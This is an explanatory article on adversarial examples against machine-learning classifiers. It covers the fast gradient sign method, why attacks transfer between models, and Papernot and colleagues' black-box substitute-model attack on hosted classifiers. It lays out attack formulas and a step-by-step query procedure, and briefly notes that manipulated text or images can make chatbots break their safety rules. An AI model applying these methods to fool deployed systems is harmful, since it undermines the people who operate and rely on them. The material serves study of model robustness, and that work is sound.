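Here *x* is the picture, *r* is the change to its pixels, *f* gives the network's label and *t* is the wrong label. This problem is too hard to solve exactly for a neural network, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of *r* and the network's loss on *t*, and adjusted the weight until they found a small change that made the network output *t*.

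The search succeeded for every picture tested on every network. AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, labelled a set of altered pictures as ostriches. The typical change to a pixel was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

Random noise does far less harm than crafted noise. On handwritten digits, crafted changes with a typical size of about 0.06 per pixel reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise of size 1 made the digits hard for a person to read, yet about half of them still got the right label.

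Szegedy and colleagues had no firm explanation. They calculated that each layer of AlexNet could magnify a change in its input by at most 2.75 to 11 times, depending on the layer, so a small change could in principle become very large after eight layers. But these are upper limits that real pictures need not reach. They also suggested that adversarial examples might lie in tiny, rare pockets, scattered so widely that every picture has one nearby, even though ordinary test pictures almost never fall into one.

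### Many small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a simpler explanation that doesn't need pockets. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, as the lender's formula does to get *z*. If an attacker changes input *i* by *r*ᵢ, the score changes by *w*ᵢ*r*ᵢ. To raise the score as much as possible without changing any input by more than ε, he raises every input with a positive weight by ε and lowers every input with a negative weight by ε. All the contributions then have the same sign, and the total is

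ε × (|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*w*ₙ|) = ε × *m* × *n*

where *m* is the average size of a weight and *n* is the number of inputs.

A 28 × 28 picture of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels. Suppose every weight is either 0.05 or −0.05, and the attacker changes each pixel by 0.1 in the direction that raises the score. Each pixel then contributes 0.005, and the score rises by 0.1 × 0.05 × 784 = 3.92. If he instead picks each direction by tossing a coin, the contributions mostly cancel. The shift averages zero, and its typical size (the standard deviation) is 0.005 × √784 = 0.14. The crafted noise therefore has 28 times the effect of typical random noise, though both change every pixel by the same amount.

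Suppose the model turns scores into probabilities as the loan model does, and some picture scores −2, which gives a probability of 12 percent. The crafted noise raises the score to 1.92, or 87 percent, while random noise of typical strength raises it only to −1.86, or 13 percent.

The gap between the effects of crafted and random noise widens with the number of inputs. If a picture has 100 times as many pixels and the weights stay the same size, crafted noise shifts the score 100 times as far, while random noise shifts it only 10 times as far. This is why a picture with thousands of pixels is easier to attack with invisible changes than a loan form with three fields.

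Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for small crafted noise to fool them. Developers prefer components that respond almost linearly because they make networks easier to train.

### The fast gradient sign method

The same reasoning gives a quick attack on a neural network. Near the original input, a straight-line approximation to the loss *L* is

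*L*(*x* + *r*) ≈ *L*(*x*) + *g*₁*r*₁ + *g*₂*r*₂ + … + *g*ₙ*r*ₙ

where *g* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the inputs. The numbers *g*ᵢ now play the part of the weights. If no input may change by more than ε, each term is largest when *r*ᵢ is ε times the sign of *g*ᵢ, which gives

*x*\* = *x* + ε · sign(*g*)

This is the fast gradient sign method. It needs one gradient calculation and one step, whereas Szegedy and colleagues had to run a long search for each picture. The step is the most damaging change possible within the limit for a linear model such as logistic regression, but only an approximation of it for a neural network.

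The helper who altered each figure on the loan form by 0.05 was using this method.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits with ε = 0.25. A logistic regression model trained to tell 3s from 7s misclassified 1.6 percent of the original digits and 99 percent of the altered ones. A neural network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4 percent of the altered digits, and its average confidence in those mistakes was 97.6 percent.

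A change of 0.25 is visible, but people can still read the digits because each pixel is more or less either ink or blank paper. A much smaller change, ε = 0.007, was enough to make GoogLeNet, a large network, label a photo differently. A change of 0.007 is about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record.

A strongly non-linear model, which gives high confidence only to inputs close to a stored reference point, misclassified 55.4 percent of the altered digits. Its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2 percent, compared with 60.6 percent on clean digits. This supports the linear explanation, though models of this type generalise poorly.

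Later measurements count against a strict version of the linear explanation. Many neural networks consist of a huge number of linear pieces joined together, and if the explanation were exactly right, a picture and its adversarial version would lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the path between them crosses many pieces, and that steps in the direction of the gradient's signs tend to cross more of them than random steps do. The network's slope could still stay roughly the same from piece to piece, since a single step would be unlikely to fool the network so often if the slope changed a lot.

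### Real patterns that break easily

The linear argument explains how small changes add up, but not why a model has weights that an attacker can exploit. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that models learn patterns that really predict the label but that a tiny change can reverse.

Suppose people who apply for loans after midnight default slightly more often. A lender's model would predict defaults more accurately on honest data by using the hour of the application. But an applicant can reverse this signal by waiting until morning. Ilyas and colleagues think that images contain many patterns that are similarly useful but easy to manipulate, most of them invisible to people.

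They define a pattern as a function *f* that gives a number for each input, scaled so that it averages zero. With labels *y* of +1 and −1, the pattern is useful if

average of *y* · *f*(*x*) > 0

and it is fragile, or "non-robust", if an attacker who makes the worst permitted change *r* to each input can turn the relationship around:

average of the lowest possible *y* · *f*(*x* + *r*) < 0

Ordinary training rewards any useful pattern, fragile or not.

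To test whether adversarial noise contains useful patterns, Ilyas and colleagues trained a model on pictures that all seemed to have the wrong label. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photos in ten classes, and proceeded as follows:

1. They trained an ordinary network on the photos.
2. For each training photo, they picked another class and added faint noise that made the network choose that class.
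3. They gave the altered photo the label of the new class. A photo of a cat might now have the label "deer", although a person would still see a cat.
4. They trained a new network from scratch on these photos and labels.
5. They tested the new network on ordinary photos with correct labels and no noise.

When the new classes were picked at random, the new network got 63.3 percent right. If the noise were meaningless, it should have done no better than guessing, which gives 10 percent. A network trained on the original photos got 95.3 percent.

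In a harder version, all photos of a given class got the same wrong label, so every cat, for example, was labeled a deer. A network that learned what cats look like from these photos would call every cat in the test a deer. The new network still got 43.7 percent right, so it must have learned a good deal from the noise. On a set of larger photos, the results were 87.9 percent for the earlier version and 64.4 percent for the harder one.

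### Objections to the experiment

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, pointed out that the noise might also contain faint traces of ordinary, visible patterns. He found that these traces could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88 percent accuracy in the version with random labels. Most of the result still holds. The objection is also weaker for the version with fixed labels, because the visible content of its photos points so strongly to the wrong answer.

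*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that some adversarial noise contains no useful pattern. Nakkiran looked for noise that fools one network while several others, trained in the same way, still give the right answer. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the mislabelling experiment with this kind of noise, and the new networks got 11.3 and 7.8 percent right, about the same as guessing. With ordinary adversarial noise, they got 62.0 and 33.4 percent right, close to the original results. Ilyas and colleagues had already accepted that fragile patterns need not be the only cause.

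*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) raises a different objection. It argues that fragile patterns are shortcuts, much like the trigger of a backdoor, which predicts a label but carries no information about the object. The researchers trained networks without labels, for instance by having them fill in hidden parts of a picture, then tested how well a simple classifier could use what each network had learned. Using pictures that contained only fragile patterns, the worst of the four training methods reached 31 percent of its accuracy with normal pictures. With only sturdy patterns, the worst method reached 79 percent. This weakens the claim that fragile patterns are as informative as visible ones, but it matters less for models trained on labels, as most classifiers and the loan model are.

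*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many fragile patterns are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.

Crawford and colleagues measured how often attacks rely on patterns that networks share and how often they rely on the quirks of one network. For each network they attacked, they trained four more that differed only in their random starting values, and checked whether the noise also changed those networks' answers. They called an attack a "bug" if the noise hardly changed the other networks' answers.

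The smallest attacks mostly exploited quirks of the attacked network, while the largest almost always used patterns that all five networks had learned. With changes of at most 1/255 per pixel, 64 percent of the successful attacks moved the other networks' answers by less than a tenth of the usual difference between the two classes. This share fell to 40 percent at 3/255, 15 percent at 5/255 and 0.2 percent at 8/255.

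Noise crafted to fool only one network also stops working more easily when the picture changes slightly. After small random shifts, flips, rotations and colour changes, 95 percent of ordinary adversarial pictures still got the label that the attacker wanted. Only 4 percent of the pictures with single-network noise did, and 86 percent went back to their correct label.

The linear and fragile-pattern explanations are easier to combine than their papers' titles suggest, though neither explains the quirks. A fragile pattern can be a faint signal spread over hundreds of pixels, and the arithmetic with 784 weights shows why such a signal is easy to reverse.

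### Why noise made for one model fools another

An attack built on one model tends to work on others. This property, called transferability, lets an attacker who can't see inside the target model build the noise on a substitute.

Szegedy and colleagues noticed in their first experiments that noise made for one model can fool another. They divided 60,000 handwritten digits into two halves and trained a network on each. The smallest noise that fooled the first network raised the second network's error rate only to 5.9 percent. When they enlarged the same noise to a typical size of 0.1 per pixel, the second network misread 43 percent of the digits. Random noise of that size produced an error rate of 2.7 percent.

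The 784-pixel example shows how this can happen. Suppose a second model also has weights of 0.05 and −0.05, but their signs match the first model's at only three quarters of the pixels. Noise crafted for the first model then pushes the second model's score in the direction the attacker wants at 588 pixels and in the opposite direction at 196. The net shift is (588 − 196) × 0.005 = 1.96, which is half the effect on the first model but 14 times the typical effect of random noise.

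Both explanations of adversarial examples predict that noise crafted against one model can also fool others trained for the same task. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that networks trained on different samples of the same data end up with similar weights because they all learn to generalise. When they crafted noise against one of twelve networks, the combined answer of all twelve was wrong 87.9 percent of the time.

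Ilyas and colleagues attributed the similarity to shared fragile patterns and tested this with their mislabelled photos. They trained five types of network on these photos, which contained noise crafted against one particular network. The types that learned most from this noise were also the types it fooled most often after normal training. Their theory predicts this result, but five types of network are a small sample.

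### Tests across five kinds of model

In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) checked whether noise also transfers between models that work in quite different ways. They compared neural networks, logistic regression, support vector machines, decision trees and nearest neighbours, all trained to read handwritten digits. A decision tree classifies an input through a series of yes-or-no tests. A nearest-neighbour model gives an input the label of the training examples most similar to it.

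They first tested transfer between models of the same kind. They trained five models of each kind on separate sets of 10,000 digits, crafted noise against each one and tried it on the other four. More than 94 percent of the attacks on one logistic regression model worked on another, as did at least 49 percent of those between neural networks. The other three kinds were more resistant.

They then trained one model of each kind on all 50,000 digits and tested noise from each on the others. Noise crafted against logistic regression fooled the support vector machine 91 percent of the time and the decision tree 87 percent. A decision tree has no gradient for an attacker to follow, but this result shows that this gives it little protection.

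The decision tree was the easiest to fool, with error rates between 47 and 89 percent depending on which model the noise came from. The neural network was the hardest, at 0.8 to 38 percent, and the nearest-neighbour model was also hard to fool. A vote among all five models was still wrong up to 44 percent of the time.

These rates come from one easy task and from visible noise, with ε = 0.25 for most of the models. The attack on the decision tree changed the pictures much less than the other attacks did, so its transfer rates aren't comparable with theirs. The ranking may not apply to other kinds of data, but the experiment shows that noise can transfer between models with almost nothing in common except their task.

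### What makes an attack transfer

Demontis and colleagues looked for the properties that decide how well an attack transfers, and found that the same ones matter for adversarial noise and for data poisoning. The straight-line approximation behind the fast gradient sign method leads to two of them. If an attacker follows the gradient of his substitute model and limits the total length of his change to ε, the target's loss rises by roughly

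ε × ‖*g*‖ × cos *θ*

where ‖*g*‖ is the length of the target's own gradient and *θ* is the angle between the two models' gradients.

The length ‖*g*‖ measures how vulnerable the target is. If the target's loss rises steeply when the inputs change, even a badly aimed attack does some harm. Complex models tend to have larger gradients, and Demontis and colleagues suggest that training methods that keep gradients small may protect against both noise and poisoning.

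The second factor, cos *θ*, measures how well the gradients line up. It is 1 if they point the same way. If they are at right angles, it is 0 and the attack has no effect to a first approximation. In the example where the signs of three quarters of the weights matched, it is 0.5.

The third factor is the substitute's complexity. An attacker who takes many small steps to increase a complex model's loss may reach a peak that exists only because of the particular records in its training data. The target, trained on other records, may have no such peak. A simpler model has a smoother loss that changes less from one training set to another, so attacks built on it usually transfer better. This may partly explain why noise from logistic regression worked so well in the tests by Papernot and colleagues.

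For poisoning, the relevant gradient is taken with respect to a planted record. Demontis and colleagues tested both kinds of attack on handwritten digits, Android malware and photos of faces, and the results agreed with their analysis.

An attacker is more likely to fool the target model if he pushes the input far past the substitute's decision boundary instead of stopping just beyond it. Szegedy and colleagues saw the same effect when they enlarged their noise. But a bigger change is easier to notice.

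### When transfer fails

It is harder for an attacker to cause one particular wrong answer than to cause an error of any kind. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a simpler linear classifier on noisy digits that had fooled a neural network. Their figures imply that it misread about 65 percent of them, but it gave the same wrong answer as the network for only 55 percent of all these digits. For the strongly non-linear model, the corresponding figures were about 29 and 16 percent. The noise wasn't aimed at any particular digit, so these results show only how often the models' mistakes coincide.

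An attack can also fail to transfer because of what the attacker changes. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attacks on a model's input from attacks on its internal representation, the list of numbers the model converts the input into.

Two networks can store the same numbers in a different order and still always give the same answers. For example, both might convert each picture into two numbers, *a* and *b*, and use *a* as the score, but the first network stores *a* first and the second stores *b* first. Any change to the picture affects both scores equally. But if an attacker adds 1 to the first stored number in each network, the first network's score rises by 1 and the second network's score doesn't change.

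Gupta and colleagues proved a general version of this. If the second network's representation has *H* numbers and is a random rotation of the first's, an attack on the representation is as likely to help the second network as to harm it. The effect is typically 1/√*H* as large as on the first network, or 5 percent when *H* is 400.

They then trained ten image networks that differed only in their random starting values. Noise added to the pictures to produce a chosen wrong label worked on new networks about as often as on the ones it was crafted for, or slightly less often. An attacker can therefore get a chosen wrong label to transfer, at least between near-identical networks. Noise added to the internal layers worked just as well on the original networks but rarely on new ones, though first-layer noise occasionally transferred, perhaps because the networks' representations hadn't yet diverged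 much at that layer.

Gupta and colleagues use this distinction to explain why attacks on chatbots transfer differently when they use pictures instead of text. Manipulated text that makes one language model break its safety rules often works on others, but two earlier studies found that manipulated pictures did not transfer between models. In many chatbots that accept pictures, a separate component converts the picture into numbers and feeds them into a language model that originally learned from text. Gupta and colleagues argue that a manipulated picture therefore acts like a change to the model's internal representation. In their tests, such pictures did transfer between models with similar enough representations.

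## How did Papernot et al. fool classifiers they could not see inside?

Transferability lets an attacker craft noise on his own model and use it against someone else's. He needs labelled examples to train his model. The researchers in most of the tests so far had thousands, but an attacker facing a company's classifier may have only a handful. The 2017 attack solves this problem by using the target's outputs as labels.

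Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *On the Integrity of Deep Learning Oracles*, an early version of the 2017 paper, described an attacker who can only send the target inputs and read the labels it returns. Computer scientists call a system queried this way an oracle.

### What the attacker could see

In this black-box attack, the attacker doesn't even know what type of model the target is. The attacker does know what goes in and what comes out, for example that the service takes a picture of a handwritten digit and returns a number from 0 to 9.

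Inside the target, each possible answer gets a probability. The attacker sees only the winner:

label(*x*) = the class *j* with the largest probability *O*ⱼ(*x*)

The target returns only a label, so a picture to which it assigns a 51 percent probability of being a 3 gets the same answer as one with a 99 percent probability. This makes the attack harder but more realistic, because a company can easily stop showing probabilities. Papernot and colleagues contrast their method with an earlier attack on malware detectors. The earlier attack relied on such scores and took six days to find 500 files that evaded detection.

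The attacker wants a small change that produces any wrong label. If the picture shows a 3, every answer except 3 counts as a success.

### Why random queries failed

To build useful noise, the attacker needs a substitute model whose decision boundaries, the borders between inputs with different labels, roughly match the target's. He can't find those borders by trying every input. Even if each pixel could only be black or white, there would be 2⁷⁸⁴ possible 28 × 28 images, a number with 237 digits.

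Papernot and colleagues tried sending the target pictures of random noise instead, but substitutes trained on the target's labels failed to learn the task. They think this is because noise doesn't resemble the pictures the target normally receives. The target has to label every picture, but its label for random noise reveals little about where it separates 3s from 8s.

Random queries would work much better against the loan model, which has only three features. A few hundred random application forms would cover the range of possible applicants fairly well, whereas almost every random 784-pixel picture looks very different from anything a person would write.

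An attacker could instead calculate the target's parameters exactly. Tramèr and colleagues did this for a small neural network, but needed 108,200 queries to recover its 2,225 parameters. Papernot and colleagues only approximated their target, and used 2,000 queries to train substitutes with more than 100,000 parameters.

### The attack step by step

1. The attacker collects a small seed set, such as ten pictures of each digit. They don't have to come from the target's training data.
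2. He chooses a type of model for the substitute. It only has to suit the kind of input, so for pictures he might use a convolutional network, a type of neural network designed for images.
3. He sends every picture in his set to the target and records the labels.
4. He trains the substitute on the pictures and those labels.
5. He makes a slightly altered copy of each picture, using the substitute to decide how to alter it, and adds the copies to the set.
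6. He repeats steps 3 to 5 several times, retraining the substitute from scratch each time.
7. He crafts noise against the finished substitute, for instance with the fast gradient sign method, and sends the altered pictures to the target.

Step 5 is the main invention. It uses the substitute's Jacobian, a table of slopes with one row for each class and one column for each pixel. Each entry shows how fast the substitute's output for that class rises as that pixel gets brighter. The attacker takes the row for the label that the target gave the picture, keeps only the signs, and calculates

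new picture = *x* + λ · sign(*J*(*x*)[label(*x*)])

Here *J* is the Jacobian and λ is the step size, usually 0.1. The formula resembles the fast gradient sign method, but Papernot and colleagues use it to choose the next query. They reasoned that the substitute needs more examples in the directions where its output changes fastest. They stress that the extra examples are meant to bring the substitute's boundaries closer to the target's, and that how well the substitute recognizes digits is secondary.

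Suppose an attacker uses this method on the lender. He submits a form with debt 0.6, late bills 0.2 and time in the job 0.4, and the lender refuses it. His substitute has already learned that refusal becomes more likely as debt and late bills increase, and less likely as time in the job increases. With λ = 0.1, the formula gives a new form with debt 0.7, late bills 0.3 and time in the job 0.3. The lender refuses that too, as the attacker would have expected.

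A step in the opposite direction would have been more informative. It gives 0.5, 0.1 and 0.5, for which the lender's formula yields *z* = −1.0, so the lender approves the loan. The attacker then knows that the boundary lies between this form and the original.

In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot and colleagues reversed the sign of λ every three rounds, so that some steps went in the opposite direction. When the target was a neural network, this raised its agreement with the substitute from 78.0 to 89.3 percent of test digits. Agreement rose by 4 to 7 percentage points for three other kinds of target but fell slightly for a decision tree. The loan example suggests that the change usually helps because the original formula always steps towards inputs that the substitute is more sure about.

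### Keeping the number of queries down

Step 5 doubles the set in every round. With *n* seed pictures, the attacker has sent *n* × 2^*ρ* queries after *ρ* rounds. With 100 seeds, that is 800 queries after three rounds, 6,400 after six and 102,400 after ten. Queries can cost money, and a defender may notice that many.

Papernot and colleagues therefore stopped the doubling after a few rounds. From then on, they extended only a fixed number of pictures per round, chosen by reservoir sampling, a standard way of drawing a random sample from a long list. If the set doubles for *σ* rounds and then grows by *κ* pictures per round, the number of queries is

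*n* × 2^*σ* + *κ* × (*ρ* − *σ*)

With *n* = 100, *σ* = 3, *κ* = 400 and *ρ* = 10, the number of queries is 800 + 2,800 = 3,600, about a twenty-eighth of 102,400. The smaller set lowered agreement with a neural network from 89.3 to 82.9 percent, still higher than the original method achieved with all its queries.

The method works better for some pairs of models than for others. Neural-network substitutes trained with both refinements agreed with most kinds of target on 77 to 83 percent of digits, but with a decision tree on only about 48 percent. Logistic regression substitutes agreed less often with most targets, though their agreement levelled off after only four rounds, or 1,600 queries. Support vector machines failed as substitutes unless the target was also a support vector machine. Support vector machine substitutes agreed with a neural network on 12 percent of digits, barely more than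 the 10 percent expected from guessing.

### MetaMind

MetaMind was a start-up that trained image classifiers for its customers. Papernot and colleagues gave it 50,000 pictures from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. After about 36 hours the service returned a classifier that was 94.97 percent accurate on pictures MetaMind had held back from training. The researchers couldn't choose or inspect the type of model.

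Papernot et al. trained one substitute starting from 100 MNIST test pictures that had not been used to train the target. After six rounds, its training set had grown to 6,400 pictures, and it classified 81.20 percent of the test digits correctly. For a second substitute, they drew the 100 starting digits themselves on a laptop trackpad, to imitate an attacker with no access to MNIST. This substitute classified only 67.00 percent of the test digits correctly.

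They then added noise with ε = 0.3 to the 10,000 test digits and sent them to MetaMind. The classifier misread 84.24 percent of the digits altered with the first substitute and 78.72 percent of those altered with the second, which was trained starting from a hundred hand-drawn digits. An attacker could therefore manage with almost none of the target's training data.

The size of the noise mattered much more. The early version of the paper lists the results for the first substitute:

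| Perturbation size (ε) | Digits that MetaMind misread |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 13.64% |
| 0.10 | 14.86% |
| 0.20 | 50.28% |
| 0.25 | 73.67% |
| 0.30 | 84.24% |
| 0.50 | 92.16% |

MetaMind's classifier misread about 5 percent of ordinary digits. Noise of 0.10 roughly tripled that error rate, and noise of 0.30 made the classifier wrong most of the time.

As the noise grew, the classifier labeled nearly every digit a 4 or an 8, except for 0s, which it still got right. At ε = 0.25, it classified 89 percent of the 3s as 8s. Papernot and colleagues suggest that the noisy pictures had some features of an 8, such as a large share of white pixels. An attacker could have made most 3s pass for 8s, but almost none pass for 1s.

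### Why a poor imitation was enough

A substitute that misclassifies a third of ordinary digits can still guide an attack on a classifier that misclassifies one in twenty. The fast gradient sign method uses only the signs of the substitute's gradient, so the substitute only has to be right more often than not about which pixels to brighten and which to darken.

In an appendix, Papernot and colleagues checked whether these signs agree. This needs the target's gradient as well, so they used a network they had trained on their own computer as the target. For each pixel they counted how often the gradient was positive in the substitute (a share *p* of the *N* test digits), in the target (*q*) and in both at once (*r*). If the two models were unrelated, *r* would be close to *p* × *q*. They measured the difference with a chi-square score:

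χ² = Σ (*rN* − *pqN*)² / (*pqN*)

The sum covers all pixels. Two sets of random signs scored 596, while real pairs of substitute and target models scored between 61,403 and 88,813, so the models' gradients are clearly related.

The relation is weaker than it looks from those figures, because the score grows in proportion to *N*, and there were 10,000 test digits. If each sign is positive about half the time, a score of 61,403 corresponds to agreement at no more than about 59 percent of pixels on average, compared with 50 percent by chance. The agreement was concentrated in the middle of the picture, on the pixels that distinguish one digit from another, so it is probably more useful to an attacker than it looks from the average. The agreement also increased as the substitute was trained for more rounds.

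Papernot and colleagues report that substitutes whose signs agreed less with the target's also fooled it less often. The chi-square score doesn't fit this pattern neatly, because it was lowest for a substitute with the same architecture, or arrangement of layers, as the target, and that substitute fooled the target most often in a separate comparison. The researchers present the analysis as an intuition and leave a formal treatment to later work.

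The same comparison showed that an attacker did not need to guess the target's architecture correctly. As the noise grew, the success rates of substitutes with other architectures levelled off between 72 and 80 percent. These substitutes fell into two groups, depending on whether they had convolutional layers.

### Traffic signs, Amazon and Google

Handwritten digits are easy to classify, so the researchers also attacked a German traffic sign classifier that they had trained on their own computer. It sorts small colour pictures, each made up of 3,072 numbers, into 43 classes. The attack needed as few as 500 seed pictures. The classifier misread between 64.24 and 69.03 percent of the altered signs.

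For the attacks on Amazon and Google, Papernot and colleagues again used classifiers trained on MNIST. Amazon's was 92.17 percent accurate on ordinary test digits and Google's about 92 percent. Both attacks started from 100 seed pictures and used noise with ε = 0.3. The table shows the share of altered digits that each classifier misread for each type of substitute.

| Queries | Amazon, neural network | Amazon, logistic regression | Google, neural network | Google, logistic regression |
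|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000, with both refinements | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

The best-known success rates, 96.19 percent against Amazon and 88.94 percent against Google, come from the version of the attack that used the fewest queries. The refinements cut the number of queries from 6,400 to 2,000 with little loss of success, and one Google result improved. But the table doesn't show how much each result would vary between runs, so small differences may be due to chance.

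Amazon stated in its documentation that its service used logistic regression, and noise crafted on one logistic regression model nearly always fools another. This explains Amazon's result and why the simpler substitute did better with 800 queries. Google had never said what kind of model its service built, so the attack on Google was a blinder test.

A nearest-neighbour classifier resisted the attack better in a preliminary test. Papernot and colleagues trained a neural-network substitute on its answers, and the substitute classified 80.64 percent of ordinary digits correctly, about as many as the substitute trained on MetaMind's answers. Yet the nearest-neighbour classifier misclassified only 27.3 percent of altered digits at ε = 0.25 and 56.7 percent at ε = 0.5. A substitute's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how often its noise will fool the target.

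### Defences that only hid the gradient

The researchers also tested the attack against two defences that were popular at the time. Adversarial training trains the target on adversarial examples with their correct labels. Defensive distillation makes a network's output almost constant around ordinary inputs.

To see what flattening does, suppose the lender multiplies all the loan model's parameters by 100. Every *z* becomes 100 times as large but keeps its sign, so the lender approves and refuses the same people as before. The applicant with *z* = 0.2 now has *z* = 20, and her probability of default rises from 0.55 to 0.999999998. Software that stores about seven digits rounds this to exactly 1. A small change in debt then has no measurable effect on the probability, and the computed gradient is zero.

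An attacker who knows all the parameters can no longer use the gradient to find which way to change the form. But the altered form that got the loan before still gets it, with *z* = −40 instead of −0.4. The lender has hidden the weakness without removing it, which the 2017 paper calls gradient masking.

A black-box attacker never uses the target's gradient. He collects the target's approvals and refusals, which haven't changed, and trains an ordinary model on them. That model has a normal gradient, which he can follow.

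Defensive distillation produces a similar effect through training. The developer trains one network, dividing its scores by a number called the temperature before converting them to probabilities, which makes the probabilities less extreme. The developer then trains a second network to reproduce these probabilities, using the same division. The second network learns to produce large scores to compensate, so when the developer removes the division before release, its probabilities are almost 0 or 1.

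The hosted services offered no way to apply distillation, so Papernot and colleagues attacked a distilled network of their own. The defence worked against noise crafted directly on that network but failed against noise crafted on a substitute trained on the network's labels.

A real defence should not produce this result. An attacker who knows everything about the target can do whatever a less informed attacker does, so he should never do worse. If he does, the target's gradient is probably misleading.

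### Adversarial training

The researchers tried adversarial training on Google's service first. They added the altered digits to the MNIST training data with their correct labels and had Google train a new classifier. It was 91.25 percent accurate on ordinary digits, slightly less than before. Papernot and colleagues then trained a new substitute for this classifier and used it to alter more digits. Google's classifier misclassified 94.2 percent of them after three rounds of queries and 100 percent after six.

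Papernot et al. suspected that Google's service used a shallow model such as logistic regression. Goodfellow and colleagues had argued that such models can't learn to resist adversarial examples, however many they see. But Papernot et al. had no access to Google's training procedure, so they couldn't confirm their suspicion or add fresh adversarial examples throughout training, as adversarial training requires.

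To test the method properly, Papernot et al. trained neural networks on their own computer. A network trained on digits with noise of ε = 0.15 misread up to 71.25 percent of the digits altered using a substitute model. A network trained with noise of ε = 0.3 misread only 1.31 percent of them when the attack used noise of the same size.

The 2017 paper concludes that training a model to resist very small changes is a form of gradient masking, because it flattens the model's output near the training examples and leaves errors slightly further away. Training on larger changes removes some of those errors. The paper therefore recommends that defenders aim to make models resist changes of a definite size.

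The comparison between the two networks is less clear-cut than that conclusion suggests, because the attacks on the first network used larger noise than its training did. Some of its failures may show only that a model trained on small noise can't handle large noise. The better evidence for masking is that noise crafted on the substitute fooled this network more often than noise crafted on the network itself, as also happened with distillation.

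The figure of 1.31 percent also applies only to handwritten digits and to noise made in a single step by the same method as the noise in the network's training. An attacker could use larger noise or a different method.

### How strong is the evidence?

The attacks showed that an outsider can fool a hosted classifier with a few hundred label queries and a hundred pictures. Before 2016, it was unclear whether any practical attack could work with so little information, but the success rates depend heavily on choices that favoured the attacker.

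The most important of these choices is the size of the noise. With ε = 0.3, each pixel can change by 30 percent of the range from black to white, or about 76 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The early version of the paper calls the changes "indistinguishable to humans", but noise of this size is plainly visible, even though people can still read the digits. In one calibration test, the researchers fooled their own neural network on 22 percent of digits at ε = 0.25 and 85 percent at ε = 0.5. They had fooled MetaMind's classifier on 74 percent at ε = 0.25, so the same amount of noise can have very different effects on two models that do the same job.

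The rates also include digits that the classifiers would have misread anyway. MetaMind's ordinary error was about 5 percent, Amazon's 7.8 percent and Google's 8 percent. Even if all of those mistakes remained, the noise must have caused at least 79 percentage points of MetaMind's best-known rate, 88 of Amazon's and 80 of Google's. The same subtraction can't be done for the traffic signs, because the paper doesn't report the target's accuracy on unaltered signs.

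None of the experiments measured how often random noise of the same size fools these classifiers. The appendix compares gradients with random signs, but that shows only that the gradients are related. Szegedy and colleagues had found that random noise affects a neural network far less than crafted noise, so it is unlikely to account for error rates above 80 percent. It could account for some of the errors at ε = 0.3, but we can't tell how many without a control.

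Counting any wrong label as a success also made the task easier. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) took on the harder task of producing a specific wrong label, chosen at random. They attacked a classifier for ordinary photos without a substitute, by repeatedly changing a picture and checking the classifier's answers, and limited the noise to ε = 0.05. When the attacker could see only the top label, the attack worked on 90 percent of 100 photos but took a median of 2.7 million queries per photo. When the attacker could see the probabilities, the median was 11,550 queries.

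Those figures aren't directly comparable with the 800 queries against Amazon, because the task was harder in every respect. Ilyas and colleagues' attacker also needs new queries for every photo, whereas a substitute, once trained, can produce noise for any number of pictures without further queries.

The researchers attacked classifiers they had ordered for the experiment, not services that anyone relied on. Those classifiers were also weak. Amazon's and Google's models misread about one digit in twelve, while a good neural network misreads fewer than one in a hundred on the same task. A bank's fraud model or a car's camera may differ in its data, its type of model and the checks around it, and the experiments didn't test any of those differences.

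According to *Stochastic Substitute Training* (2018), many researchers later used the attack to show that their defences were robust in a black-box setting. But a failed attack is weak evidence of robustness, because the substitute may have been a bad match for the target. Neural-network substitutes agreed with a decision tree on fewer than half of the test digits, yet decision trees were the easiest of the five kinds of model to fool with noise designed to fool other models.

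## What do the 2017 results imply for predictive systems in use today?

Many readers conclude from Papernot et al. (2017) that, in general, keeping a model secret doesn't protect it, and that an attacker needs only its output labels and a small number of queries. If all of this is true, anyone who can send inputs to a predictive system and see its decisions can make it fail.

Later work supports some parts of this lesson better than others. Secrecy has proved to be weak protection, and attackers can now fool some commercial models without querying them. But attacks that rely only on a model's labels can take millions of queries on harder tasks, and there is little evidence that criminals use these methods.

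### Copying a model through its outputs

The lender's model has four parameters, and an attacker who sees its scores can recover all of them with four queries. The forecast *p* is a known function of *z*, so he can reverse it:

*z* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

Each query then gives him one equation in the unknown parameters. A form with all three figures at 0 returns *p* = 0.119, so *z* = *b* = −2. A form with debt at 1 and the others at 0 returns *p* = 0.881, so *z* = 2 and *w*₁ = 4. Two more forms give him *w*₂ and *w*₃.

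If the lender's website rounds its forecasts to whole percentages, the same four queries give weights of about 3.98, 4.94 and −2.60 instead of 4, 5 and −3. These errors hardly matter to someone crafting adversarial noise, because the fast gradient sign method uses only the signs of the weights.

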